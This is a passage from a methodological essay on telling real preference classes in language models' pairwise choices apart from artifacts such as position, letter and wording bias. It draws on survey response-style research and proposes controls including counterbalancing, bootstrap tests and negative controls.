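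A scale-adjusted latent class model would not solve this problem, because it raises or lowers the noise on all items together. Some methods for separating judgement from noise have a similar limit. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as concreteness, five times each at a temperature of 1. They attributed 17% of the variation in ratings to differences in how individual models judged particular words, beyond overall bias and random noise. But their analysis assumes equal random noise for every word, so it does not identify which words a model is unsure about.

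### Is Denver a second opinion or a gap in knowledge?

Denver is a real example. In the Vermont study, some of DeepSeek-R1 14B's components place it near the top of the 50 cities and the others place it near the bottom. The gap between its highest and lowest scores is about 25, enough to make the choice between Denver and most other cities virtually certain within each component. Sets of three cities that included Denver also violated strong stochastic transitivity more often, at 13.8% compared with an average of 5.7%.

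A single ranking predicts much the same data as the components if Denver's utility is very uncertain. If that utility varies by far more than the other cities' utilities differ from each other, Denver will beat large and small cities at nearly the same rate. The components predict this too, because Denver wins in the 41% of answers where it ranks near the top and loses in the rest. If the uncertainty were moderate, Denver would win more often against smaller cities, and we could tell the two explanations apart by its win rates.

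DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, so each component may correspond to a real event in its reasoning. For example, it might sometimes recall the population of metropolitan Denver, about three million, and sometimes that of the city proper, about 700,000. Two beliefs about Denver's population would then explain the components, without two complete rankings of cities. A researcher could check this by reading the reasoning, or by asking for Denver's population many times and seeing whether the estimates form two clusters.

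The components may also combine unrelated uncertainties. Chawla and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's components differ on Detroit as well. Suppose the model places Denver above all the other cities in 40% of answers and below them in 60%, and independently does the same with Detroit. When both are high or both are low, it picks between them at random. Each then beats every other city 40% of the time, and they split their own comparison evenly. A mixture of two complete rankings would give exactly the same rates, with 40% of the weight on one that puts both cities at the top and 60% on one that puts both at the bottom. So would a mixture in which Denver is often high when Detroit is low. Pooled counts therefore can't show whether the two errors occur together, although a fitted component always puts them in one ranking.

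The same applies to moral questions, where a component that moves a few types of person up or down may only reflect separate uncertainties about each. A component with a theme is harder to explain this way, because unrelated uncertainties would rarely put all the children on one side and all the executives on the other. The public's answers to the Moral Machine produced components with themes, but Gemma 3's did not.

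## What do response styles in human surveys teach about such classes?

People also have habits when they answer questionnaires. Some agree with almost everything, and others nearly always tick an end of the scale. Survey researchers call these habits response styles. They have known since the 1950s that response styles can distort measurements of opinion, and they have built models that estimate style and opinion separately. Researchers who analyse school tests have studied a related problem, in which an overly simple formula produces extra classes.

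*Validity of Three IRT Models* distinguishes four main response styles. Acquiescence is a preference for answers that state agreement, and disacquiescence is a preference for answers that state disagreement. Extreme responding is a tendency to choose the ends of a rating scale, and midpoint responding is a tendency to choose the middle. Earlier research found that these habits are fairly stable over time and across questionnaires.

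A forced choice between A and B has no endpoints or midpoint, so survey response styles don't transfer directly to language models. The closest counterpart of acquiescence is a preference for one letter or position, because both push answers in one direction regardless of the question. A model that answers "equal" whenever the prompt allows it resembles a midpoint responder, and the sharp class in the temperature example resembles an extreme responder.

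A response style can form a class of its own. In *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, researchers fitted a mixture to people's satisfaction with five aspects of their jobs, rated from 0 to 10. People in one class mostly answered 0 or 10, and they treated the scale for job security and flexibility almost as a yes-or-no question. In another class, the two lowest and two highest numbers covered most of the range. The researchers named these classes after how people used the scale. Each class can contain both satisfied and dissatisfied people, so a person's class is weak evidence of what they think of their job.

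### How a model separates style from attitude

A single answer is not enough to identify a response style. Someone who totally agrees that immigrants can be trusted may feel strongly about it, or may choose an extreme answer to every question.

Researchers detect acquiescence with balanced questions, in which half the statements favour a view and half oppose it. Kieruj and Moors (2013), in *Response style behavior*, asked people whether they really liked trips into the countryside and whether they found the countryside very boring. Someone who agrees with both of these conflicting statements is probably agreeing out of habit.

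To detect extreme responding, researchers ask about two largely unrelated topics. An attitude can explain why a person's answers about one topic go together, but not why people who use the ends of the scale for that topic also use them for the other. In *Diagnosing Response Style Behavior by Means of a Latent-Class Factor Approach* (2003), Guy Moors applied this idea to a Belgian survey of ethnic minorities. He found the same extreme style in answers about gender roles and ethnic discrimination. Accounting for this style improved his estimates of how the attitudes varied with people's background.

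Moors used a latent class factor model, which places each person on several scales at once, with a few levels on each. An ordinary mixture instead gives each class its own free pattern of answers. Two attitudes and one response style, each with three levels, make 27 possible combinations, but these form a grid, so style can vary while the attitudes stay the same.

Morren (2011), in *The survey response*, explains the model step by step and adds a restriction that makes attitude and style easier to tell apart. For one attitude, the probability of answer c on a five-point scale is proportional to

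exp(a꜀ + c × λ × F + e꜀ × E)

where F is the person's attitude and E is the person's style. The number a꜀ sets how popular answer c is in general, λ sets how strongly the question depends on the attitude, and e꜀ is a separate weight for each answer. Because the formula multiplies the attitude by the answer's number, a stronger attitude can only push answers towards one end. The style weights are free, so a style can make both ends more likely at the same time.

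In the five-point version of Kieruj and Moors's questionnaire, the estimated style weights for answers 1 to 5 were 2.42, −1.65, −1.46, −1.65 and 2.35. If two people have the same attitudes but one is at the bottom of the style scale (E = 0) and the other is at the top (E = 1), the second person's odds of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 are about 59 times the first person's. The formula doesn't require the weights to form this U shape, and the researcher calls the factor extreme responding only after seeing it in the estimates.

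Morren tested the approach on a 2002 survey of 3,574 heads of household from the four largest ethnic minorities in the Netherlands. Five statements concerned Dutch society, such as whether it is hostile to immigrants, and five concerned family life, such as whether children should live at home until they marry. She compared models by their BIC, a score that is lower for models that fit well with few parameters.

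| Model | BIC |
|---|---|
| Two attitudes, with free weights for each answer | 88,516 |
| Two attitudes that can push answers only one way | 90,467 |
| One attitude with free weights, and a style | 87,080 |
| Two attitudes with free weights, and a style | 85,507 |
| Two attitudes that can push answers only one way, and a style | 85,470 |

Without a style factor, the two supposed attitudes made both ends of the scale more likely, which makes no sense for an opinion. They had absorbed the tendency to choose extreme answers. When Morren added a style factor, the BIC fell by about 3,000 and each attitude pushed answers in one direction. Requiring the attitudes to work in one direction made the fit much worse without a style factor, but slightly improved the BIC with one. A model with one attitude and a style factor did worse than one with two attitudes and a style factor, so the style factor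 was not standing in for a missing attitude.

The Vermont mixture is in a similar position to Morren's models without a style factor, because its utilities have to account for any habit that its coin-flip term can't.

Separating style from attitude also takes assumptions. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of family values and gender roles across Europe, required acquiescence to affect every question equally and to be unrelated to the attitudes, on the grounds that a style factor with unequal effects might pick up some hidden content. Kieruj and Moors tested the assumption of equal effects on their own data. The BIC fell from 70,027 to 69,952 when they made the styles affect all 12 questions equally, and rose to 70,443 when they required the same of the attitudes.

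The correction also depends on how the researcher models the style. *Correcting for Extreme Response Style* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2023) compared two common models of extreme responding and showed that they imply different probabilities for the answers.

### Does a style belong to the person or the form?

Some researchers reserve the term "response style" for habits that come from the person, and call habits that come from the test conditions "response sets". A better questionnaire can prevent a response set, but a response style needs a statistical correction.

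Kieruj and Moors tested this with 6,843 members of a Dutch panel recruited from randomly chosen households. They randomly assigned each person to a scale with 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 or 11 answer options. Everyone rated the same 12 statements, with a balanced set of four each on working mothers, nature and immigrants. The table shows the BIC for models with and without the two styles. The groups differed in size, so BIC values are comparable only within a row.

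| Answers on the scale | Attitudes only | With acquiescence | With extreme responding | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56,221 | 56,214 | 55,050 | 55,039 |
| 6 | 20,839 | 20,798 | 20,294 | 20,284 |
| 7 | 22,617 | 22,620 | 22,016 | 22,004 |
| 9 | 27,122 | 27,131 | 26,490 | 26,472 |
| 10 | 28,565 | 28,549 | 27,695 | 27,680 |
| 11 | 55,294 | 55,255 | 53,759 | 53,722 |

Extreme responding appeared on every scale and greatly improved the fit each time, while acquiescence made little difference. The model also estimated each person's extreme responding fairly accurately (an R² of 0.68 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect), but not their acquiescence (0.17 to 0.33).

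Kieruj and Moors tested whether the extreme style was a trait of the person by using questionnaires that the same people had answered earlier. They picked 18 largely unrelated questions, so that few people would hold extreme views on all of them, and counted each person's extreme answers. The count correlated at 0.37 to 0.49 with the style score from the experiment. Extreme responders also tended to be older and more sociable, and to value strong opinions. Gender, income and education made no significant difference.

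Kieruj and Moors conclude "beyond reasonable doubt" that extreme responding depends much more on the person than on the test. They have good evidence that the person matters, since correlations of that size mean that the two measures share 14% to 24% of their variation, which is substantial for different questions asked months or years apart. But the experiment varied only the number of answer options. Every group saw numbered scales with labels at the two ends, and no one could answer "don't know", so the results can't rule out that other features of the form matter. Morren regards extreme responding as a trait that some questions bring out more than others.

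Acquiescence may depend more on the test. Kieruj and Moors took two of their question sets from a longer, face-to-face survey in which other researchers had found clear acquiescence. They suggest that tiredness could explain the difference.

Their analysis also shows that the number of classes can mean little. In the five-answer group, the BIC kept falling as they raised the number of levels on each factor from two to six. They stopped at three because four gave much the same results and each extra level made the computation much slower. The levels were points on a continuous scale, so using three didn't imply that there were exactly three kinds of extreme responder.

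### Extra classes in school tests

The Rasch model, often used to analyze school tests, gives the chance of a correct answer as the logistic function of a student's ability minus the question's difficulty. It has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with the student and the question as the two competitors. A mixture Rasch model divides the students into classes and gives each class its own set of difficulties. Researchers use it to find groups who approach a test differently, for example by using different methods to solve the problems.

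Alexeev, Templin and Cohen (2011), in *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model*, applied the mixture Rasch model to a statewide mathematics test and found several classes. A richer model fitted the same questions with a single class. That model allows for lucky guesses and lets questions differ in discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Alexeev and colleagues then simulated students who all belonged to one class and questions that differed in difficulty and discrimination. Fitting the mixture Rasch model again required more than one class.

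Suppose, for example, that half the students have an ability of 1 and half have an ability of −1. Most questions have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, so the strong students get them right 73% of the time and the weak students 27%. A few questions have the same difficulty but a discrimination of 2, so the strong students get them right 88% of the time and the weak students 12%. A single Rasch class cannot describe this wider gap. Two classes can, if the questions with a discrimination of 2 are given a difficulty of −1 for the strong students and 1 for the weak students. A teacher who saw these classes might conclude that half the students had never been taught the material.

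In another simulation, Alexeev and colleagues changed the discrimination of one to ten questions in a 30-question test. The milder the change, the more questions they had to alter to produce a spurious second class. They also simulated students who belonged to two real classes. Both the mixture Rasch model and a mixture model that let discrimination vary between questions then favoured two classes over one. So a more flexible model of each class does not necessarily hide real classes.

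Other wrong assumptions have the same effect:

- Sen (2014) simulated a single class of students whose abilities did not follow a bell curve. Mixture Rasch models produced spurious classes when the abilities had two peaks or were spread evenly. Mixtures with a richer formula coped better.
- In *The Impact of Multidimensionality on Extraction of Latent Classes*, the simulated tests measured two abilities at once. The mixture Rasch model tended to find more classes than there were abilities.
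- Lee (2012), in *The Impact of Missing Data on the Dichotomous Mixture IRT Models*, found that missing answers could create spurious classes, as refusals can with language models.

The simulations with two abilities resemble a chooser that compares items on several attributes, a case Chawla and colleagues did not model. But each student answers many questions, so a mixture model can group students by all their answers, whereas one fitted to separate calls can use only the choice rates.

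### The order of a list

The 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, included an experiment on list order. Interviewers gave people a card with 13 qualities that a child might have and asked which three were the most desirable. Two thirds of the people saw the list in a standard order, and one third saw it in reverse. The table shows how many of the 1,351 people who answered every part chose each of several qualities.

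| Quality | Place on the standard list | Chosen from the standard list | Chosen from the reversed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1st | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3rd | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5th | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Is considerate of others | 11th | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13th | 6.5% | 16.4% |

People favoured qualities near the top of the card. Good manners fell from fifth place to eleventh when the list was reversed, and consideration rose from sixth to third. Honesty came first and judgment second in both orders. Order had almost no effect on which three qualities people considered least important, perhaps because by then they knew the list and had fewer qualities left to choose from.

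The researchers expected this preference for early items because people reading a list give the first items more thought, and many settle for the first answers that seem good enough. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the last ones should have the advantage, because people have more time to think about them. The preference for early items was stronger among people with less education and a smaller vocabulary. Assignment to the two lists was not fully random. The people who saw the standard list were better educated, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

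If someone pooled the two groups and lost the record of who saw which list, a mixture model might find one class that values manners and honesty and another that values consideration and good schoolwork. These classes would partly reflect the order in which people saw the qualities. Reversing the list also changed the correlations between qualities, but the underlying dimension of parental values, which the researchers estimated from all 13 qualities, was essentially the same in both groups. An order effect can therefore greatly change the results for single items without changing the broad contrast between people.

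The usual remedy is to shuffle the list for each person. This evens out the effect, but it isn't always practical, and it doesn't show how large the effect was. Vriens, Moors and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling for response order effects in ranking items*, instead used a model that estimated the effect of order along with people's values. Their data came from a Dutch survey in which people ranked what they value in a job. As in the American experiment, items near the beginning had an advantage. The model also accounts for the fact that one item in a ranking can rise only if another falls.

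Some classes appear whether respondents rank items or rate them. Moors, Vriens and Gelissen compared rankings and ratings of the same work values and found two classes in both formats. One put intrinsic rewards first, such as interesting work, and the other put extrinsic rewards first, such as pay. The remaining classes differed between the formats. With only one format, the researchers would have had no reason to trust the two shared classes more than the others.

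### Do language models have traits or response styles?

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 language models tests that psychologists give people. Their main test was a 300-statement personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. It measures five traits, with roughly equal numbers of forward and reverse statements for each. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward statement and "I keep my cool" is a reverse one.

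Their method compares a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of statement. Writing θ for the trait, b for the bias and m for the middle of the scale, the expected averages are

forward = θ + b

reverse = 2m − θ + b

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, and the bias moves them in the same direction. On a scale from 1 to 5, four respondents might look like this:

| Respondent | Trait | Bias | Forward average | Reverse average |
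|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, no bias | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Calm, no bias | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| In between, prefers high numbers | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| In between, prefers low numbers | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

If respondents differ only in the trait, as in the first two rows, the averages have a correlation of −1. If they differ only in bias, as in the last two, the correlation is 1. When both vary, and the trait and the bias are unrelated, the share of the variation that comes from bias is

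(1 + ρ) / 2

where ρ is the correlation between the two averages.

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and 0.68 among models, so bias accounts for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% between models. Five of the models gave the same number for every statement. Without them, the correlations among models were 0.55 to 0.74, so bias still accounts for at least 78% of the variation.

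These percentages compare bias with differences in the trait, so a high percentage need not mean a large bias. If all the models had nearly the same personality, even small biases would account for most of the variation. This is probably part of the explanation, since the models' trait scores were close together, near the middle of the scale. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were about as biased as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Among the 46 open models, larger models were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not significant for any trait.

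Training models to please their users doesn't readily explain the bias. It would make all models lean towards agreement, but some leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones.

### Consistent answers without a trait

Meyer and colleagues also used 24 tests of risk attitudes. Some are forced choices, such as between a safe lottery A and a risky lottery B. If the risky lottery is always labelled B, a model that always picks B, whatever the lotteries are, will seem both risk-seeking and very consistent.

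This happened across all 29 tests. On tests with nearly all the questions worded in one direction, the models' answers to different questions had an average correlation of 0.61, which psychologists would usually take as a sign of a reliable test. On balanced tests, the average was close to zero. The larger the share of reversed questions, the less consistent the models' answers were, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. The researchers also tried showing the models their earlier questions, reading the models' scores instead of the written answers, and reversing the order of the options. In all ten combinations, the correlation was between −0.83 and −0.95.

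A preference class can seem consistent for the same reason. If its top items tended to appear first or to be labelled with a letter the model favours, choices within the class will agree even if the model has no preference among the items.

The bias was fairly stable within each model, more so between similar tests than between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. It was larger on the risk tests than on the personality questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the models saw more about personality questionnaires in training. They also caution that many of the statements, such as "I like to go to parties", may not make sense for a language model. A poor trait score could then reflect a problem with the questionnaire, and the model might still have stable dispositions of another kind.

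### What remains after removing a bias

The word ratings that Kriegmair and Wulff collected can reveal differences between models that a general bias cannot explain. There were 14 scales, including how pleasant and how moral each word is. For each scale, the researchers divided the ratings into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model and word together) + noise

The word term is the part of a word's rating that is common to all the models. The model term is a bias that shifts all of a model's ratings by the same amount. The combined term is the part of a model's rating of a particular word that the other two terms don't explain.

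On average, Kriegmair and Wulff attributed 32.1% of the variation to agreement about words and 16.9% to the combined term. The combined term's share ranged from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. In simulated data without such differences, it stayed below 0.033%. A model's deviations on 13 scales also predicted its deviations on the remaining scale 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' deviations did.

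The result is compatible with that of Meyer and colleagues, because the two percentages are shares of different things. Meyer and colleagues averaged each model's answers over dozens of statements before comparing bias with trait, so an unusual reaction to one statement mostly averaged out. Kriegmair and Wulff kept every rating and modeled unusual reactions with a separate term. A model could have no distinctive level of neuroticism and still differ from other models in how it rates thousands of words.

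Some of the 16.9% could still come from a response style. The model term removes a habit of giving high or low ratings, but it can't remove extreme responding. Suppose the average ratings of three words are 2, 3 and 4, and one model answers 1, 3 and 5. Its average is still 3, so its bias is zero. Its deviations of −1, 0 and 1 go into the combined term, although it ranks the words in the same order as the average ratings. A factor like the one Moors used for extreme responding could separate this habit from real disagreement about the words.

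### Differences between models and classes within one model

Both studies compare models with one another, but researchers look for preference classes within a single model's answers. A bias can account for all the differences between models without creating any classes within them. Suppose one model leans towards high numbers, another leans towards low numbers, and neither lean ever varies. A mixture model will find two classes in their pooled answers, although there is only one class in each model's own answers. The figure of 81% to 90% therefore doesn't estimate the share of preference classes that are spurious.

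Meyer and colleagues could not have observed classes within a model, because they treated each model as one respondent and set the temperature to zero to remove variation between calls. Their results are still indirectly relevant to preference classes, because they found that many models have a considerable preference for certain numbers or labels. A constant preference of this kind can distort choice rates enough to produce extra orderings within one model.

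The human studies also depend on having many answers from each person. Kieruj and Moors had 12 from each person in the experiment and another 18 from earlier questionnaires. They could identify a style because the same person showed it on questions about mothers, nature and immigrants. Separate calls to a language model share only the weights and the prompt, so if a habit appeared in some calls but not in others with the same prompt, a statistical model like Moors's could not detect it.

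The weights are the same in every call, so they cannot divide the calls into groups, but the prompt can. A prompt wording is therefore the closest equivalent to a survey respondent. The same wording can appear in many questions and bias the answers to all of them in its own way. Blumer and colleagues saw a position bias carry over from names to cities, which is the kind of pattern Moors looked for in people. With 50 wordings, a researcher could fit a style factor in much the same way. The Vermont study had four versions of its instructions for each task, too few to show much about response styles.

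## Which controls separate a preference class from an artifact?

To show that a fitted class is a preference, a researcher has to rule out the other explanations. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | Rival explanation it removes | Rival explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cross orders, letters and wordings | Some items had better places or letters than others | Balanced biases still distort the choice rates |
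| Give the one-ranking model terms for order, letter, wording and noise | Simple biases and uncertain items broke the Bradley-Terry formula | The formula is wrong in some other way |
| Simulate answers from that model and refit the mixture | The mixture finds extra classes in answers that follow one ranking | The simulation lacks an effect that the real answers contain |
| Predict new pairs, wordings and orders | The classes fit quirks of particular pairs or prompts | A bias affects all the prompts alike |
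| Compare the classes across conditions | The classes are testing conditions | The utilities of related items rise and fall together |
| Repeat the analysis on negative controls | The method finds classes whatever the subject | A bias affects only questions about values |

### Asking the questions

The researcher should use every wording with both orders and draw new letters for every call. All the combinations are needed because one change to a prompt can alter the effect of another. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models, each of which played five characters. They wrote five equivalent versions each of the character description, the instruction, the question and the answer symbols, which makes 625 prompts for each character and question. In most models, changes to the instruction and the symbols moved the answers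 further than the paraphrases did. For many questions, these supposedly harmless changes explained more of the variation than the change of character. Much of the variation came from combinations of changes, which a researcher who varies one thing at a time would miss.

Relabeling the options with fresh letters helps distinguish a label bias from a preference, much as the balanced questions of Meyer and colleagues distinguish a bias from a trait. This control also takes little time. Chawla and colleagues needed less than two hours to collect the answers to all four tasks for four of the seven models in the Vermont study, so they could repeat those runs with fresh letters in a day.

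The researcher should fix the temperature and report it, along with top-p, the reasoning setting and the program used to query the model. Refusals, ties and unreadable answers should stay in the data as separate outcomes so the researcher can check whether they depend on the items, the order or the wording before deciding whether to drop them.

For each pair, the report should also state whether the model was locked onto one position. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* tests this by comparing majorities, but random answers often look locked under that test. With 20 answers in each order, a stricter rule could require the model to pick the same position at least 18 times in each. Random answers would meet that rule in fewer than one in ten million pairs.

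### Giving one ranking a fair chance

The single-utility models in the Vermont study left out the side effects of the test. A fairer competitor for the mixture would include them:

P(A over B) = α/2 + (1 − α) × Φ(λ_w × G / √(v(A) + v(B)))

G = u(A) − u(B) + o × b_w + c(A's letter) − c(B's letter)

Φ is again the cumulative normal curve, and the other symbols are:

- u is an item's utility, and v is the variance of that utility from one answer to the next, which is large for items the model is unsure about.
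- o is 1 if A comes first and −1 if A comes second, and b_w is the position bias under wording w.
- c is the model's liking for a letter.
- λ_w sets how closely the choices follow the ranking under wording w.
- α is the share of coin flips.

A wording can change the position bias and the sharpness of the choices, but the ranking stays the same across wordings. To fix the scale, the analyst makes the utilities and the letter terms each sum to zero, sets the average v to a constant and sets λ to 1 for one wording. With 50 items, 26 letters and four wordings, the model has 131 free parameters, about half as many as the Vermont mixture.

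Fitting a model with terms for order, letters and wording requires a record of all three for each answer. If Chawla and colleagues saved the letters, they could estimate the letter terms without asking new questions. Even if their program drew the letters only once per pair, each letter labelled about 94 pairs. That is enough to detect a general preference for a letter, but not a reaction to one letter beside a particular joke.

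The model can still be wrong because it assumes that b is the same for every pair under a given wording, although the analyst can relax this by letting b vary around an average. It also doesn't allow for the language model comparing items on several attributes at once.

### When can an order term be separated from utilities?

*DIAL* (Cai et al., September 2026) proves that, under the logistic formula with a single b, answers determine both the utilities and the order effect b exactly when two conditions hold. First, the comparisons link all the items, directly or through other items. Second, no fixed adjustments to the items' utilities could reproduce the effect of order. Showing a single pair in both orders is enough to meet the second condition.

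The second condition can hold even if every pair appears in only one order. Suppose a researcher always shows the lower-numbered of two items first. The log-odds of choosing it are 1 for items 1 and 2, 1 for items 2 and 3, and −1 for items 1 and 3. Without a position bias, the third figure would be the sum of the other two, which is 2. With a bias, that sum contains b twice and the third figure contains it once, so

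b = 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3

A researcher who compares only parks with clinics, and always shows the park first, cannot distinguish a preference for parks from a bias towards the first position. Adding b to the utility of every park has the same effect on the choices as a bias of b towards the first position, so collecting more answers does not help.

Even when both conditions are met, the best-fitting b is infinite if the model always picks the first option, which makes the estimate unusable. But the order term is useful in practice. Cai and colleagues took five order-sensitive judges and made 95% of the comparisons appear in one order. A fit that ignored both the order and the judge's identity became much worse at predicting human preferences, while the fits with order terms remained stable.

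A bias towards a feature that stays with the item is much harder to remove. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that favour elaborate answers. If every answer has its own free quality score, raising the scores of all elaborate answers and lowering the assumed bias by the same amount leaves every choice probability unchanged. In 48 sets of real comparisons, all values of the bias fitted equally well, and 26 times as much data did not help. A corrected ranking therefore depends on the analyst's prior assumptions about the bias.

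If joke 7 were always labelled K, a preference for the joke could not be distinguished from a preference for the letter. Using fresh letters separates the two. Xu and colleagues separated content from elaboration by showing the same content in a plain and an elaborate version.

### Simulating a model with one ranking

The enlarged model makes it possible to ask how many classes the mixture would report if the language model had only one ranking. The test runs as follows:

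1. Fit the enlarged one-ranking model to the real answers.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate an answer to every question, keeping the real orders, letters, wordings and number of repetitions.
3. Pool the simulated answers in the same way as the real ones.
4. Fit the mixture with the same settings as before, and record the effective component count.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 99 simulated data sets.
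6. Count the simulated data sets whose component count is at least as high as the real one, add 1 and divide by 100. The result is the p-value.

Suppose the real count is 1.84. If 60 of the 99 simulated counts are at least that high, the p-value is 0.61, and the real count is no evidence of a second ordering. If none of them are that high, the p-value is 0.01, and the biases in the enlarged model explain the count poorly. The cause could be a second ordering or an effect that the model omits.

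Statisticians call this method a parametric bootstrap. Geoffrey McLachlan proposed it in 1987 for choosing the number of bell curves in a mixture, and *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) gives the steps but warns that the method is not guaranteed to work. *Testing for Homogeneity in Mixture Models* (2013) proved that a version for testing one class against a mixture gives the right error rate in large samples, but the proof covers simpler data than pairwise choices. According to *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018), the p-value is biased because the simulations use parameters estimated from the same data being tested.

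No published study appears to have run the full test on a language model's choices. Chawla and colleagues did not fit their mixture to the data they simulated for the transitivity test, and their other artificial data contained no effects of order, letters or wording. The nearest precedent is Kriegmair and Wulff, who simulated word ratings 100 times from a statistical model in which no language model reacted distinctively to particular words, and refitted their full model each time. They were testing for differences between ten language models, so they had no classes to count. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) sorted its personas into classes, but omitted the bootstrap test because the software did not support it for that kind of data.

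Computing time may be one reason. Chawla and colleagues allowed 32 to 96 processor-hours for each mixture fit, so 99 refits could take up to 9,500 processor-hours for one model and task. Nineteen refits are enough for a test at the 5% level, because a real count above all 19 simulated ones has a p-value of 1/20. Running 19 for each of the 28 combinations of model and task would take 17,000 to 51,000 processor-hours, about what they allowed for their 720 fits to artificial data. With 28 tests at the 5% level, one or two would come out positive by chance.

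### What to hold out

A researcher can test a mixture's predictions on new answers, new pairs, new wordings or new orders.

| Held out | What success shows | What could still cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Some answers to every question | The mixture describes the choice rates for these questions | Any stable bias, even on a single pair |
| All answers about some pairs | The pattern extends across pairs | Position bias, uncertain items or a wrong curve |
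| All answers under some wordings | The pattern does not depend on the wordings used in the fit | A bias common to all the wordings |
| One order of each pair | The choices follow the items rather than their places | Uncertain items, or letters that stay with their items |

Holding out orders directly tests for a constant position bias, which holding out pairs, as Chawla and colleagues did, can't rule out. For each pair, the researcher fits the model on one randomly chosen order and tests it on the other. Suppose a park beats a clinic 55% of the time when the park comes first and 5% of the time when it comes second. A mixture with no order term predicts the same rate for both orders, so if it learns the 55% rate, it will be off by 50 percentage points on the other order. The enlarged model, which includes an order term b, can learn b from the other pairs. Under the logistic formula, a single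 ranking would then produce the 5% rate if the clinic led by about 1.4 and the bias was about 1.6.

Squared errors also need a baseline. Even a perfect prediction of the true rate differs from the observed rate, because the observed rate comes from a limited number of answers. If the true rate is p and there are M answers, this unavoidable error averages p(1 − p)/M. With a rate of 0.5 and 80 answers, it is about 0.003. A fall in total error from 0.009 to 0.006 is then a reduction of one third, but it removes about half of the error that a better model could avoid.

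### Do the same classes return?

If a class reflects a real preference, it should reappear under wordings that weren't used to find it. The researcher can divide the wordings into two sets, fit the mixture to each and compare the difference between the two classes' utilities for each item. If one class rates parks higher than the other does under the first set of wordings, it should do so under the second set too. Comparing whole rankings is misleading because the two classes may agree about most items, so even classes that don't match will correlate highly. Running the same test on answers simulated from a single ranking shows how much agreement to expect by chance.

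Ren and colleagues ran a simpler check of this kind on their finding that an imaginary user's attitudes affect choices the user is indifferent about. They tested two models with three other ways of stating the indifference, using both orders and both assignments of answer codes. The effect remained in each case, though its size varied with the model and the options.

Stable choices alone are weak evidence of a preference, because a model that does not process part of the prompt will choose the same way when that part changes. Schwager and colleagues found that some changes barely affected the smallest models, and attributed this to the models' failure to process the text.

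The researcher should also check whether the testing condition predicts class membership. The class behind a single answer can't be observed directly, but the researcher can estimate each class's share of the answers separately for every condition, keeping the class's utilities fixed across conditions. Wording does not predict membership if a class supplies 30% of the answers under every wording, but if it supplies 90% under one wording and 5% under the others, the class mostly reflects the effect of that wording.

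Order requires a different comparison, because a layout that puts the park first in one pair may put it second in another. For pairs on which the classes strongly disagree, the analyst can compare how often the minority's favourite wins in each position. If a real minority of 30% exists, its favourite should win about 30% of the time in both positions. Rates of 55% in one position and 5% in the other also average 30%, but they suggest position bias.

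### Questions where value classes should not appear

A negative control is a test in which the effect of interest can't occur, so any sign of it must come from something else. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea for medical research. To check whether a drug causes an illness, researchers can look at a second illness that the drug cannot cause. If the drug seems to cause that one too, something is wrong with the comparison. The second illness must have no causal link to the drug, and it must be subject to the same biases as the first. The researchers should also decide in advance what they will count as no effect.

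For language models, factual questions such as those in the Vermont study meet the first condition. The effective component counts in that study average 2.4 on the two judgement tasks and 2.3 on the two factual ones. Of the four tasks, the Moral Machine has the highest average, at 2.8, and jokes have the lowest, at 2.0. A high count is therefore weak evidence of competing values.

City populations may not meet the second condition, because position bias has less effect when a model knows the answer. Half-lives have the opposite problem, because gaps in knowledge can produce classes unrelated to layout. *Negative controls*, a paper about the method's limits, warns that a control can miss a bias or pick up an irrelevant one, and that opposing biases can cancel out in it.

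Meaningless items avoid gaps in knowledge, but Blumer and colleagues found that models can still have preferences among them. Such items are useful for detecting false value classes, provided the researcher doesn't expect even splits. For a control that should split evenly, the researcher can offer the same item twice. The utility gap is then zero, so any departure from 50% must come from the order, the letters or the wording. Some models may point out that the options are identical, and the researcher should record that as an outcome.

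Random rankings are a useful control for the labels researchers give to classes. Blumer and colleagues drew three random rankings of the numbers in their study and three of the names, and measured how often each feature won. Their table marks six of the roughly 80 results as significantly different from 50%. In one random ranking, the larger number won only 41% of the time. A researcher who searches a class's top items for a theme will therefore often find one.

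With enough controls, a researcher can measure the size of the bias as well as detect it. Bots and colleagues describe a method that uses many negative controls to show what results look like when there is no effect. The original study used 37 controls in one case and 67 in another. In a comparable study of language models, researchers would fit the mixture to dozens of factual and meaningless tasks, and would take a moral task's component count seriously only if it exceeded nearly all the counts from those tasks.

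### A two-class result from start to finish

Suppose a researcher gives a model pairs drawn from 40 public projects, including parks and clinics, and asks which project in each pair a town should fund. In a mixture fitted to the pooled answers, one class has 70% of the weight and puts clinics first, and the other has 30% and puts parks first. The effective component count is 1.84.

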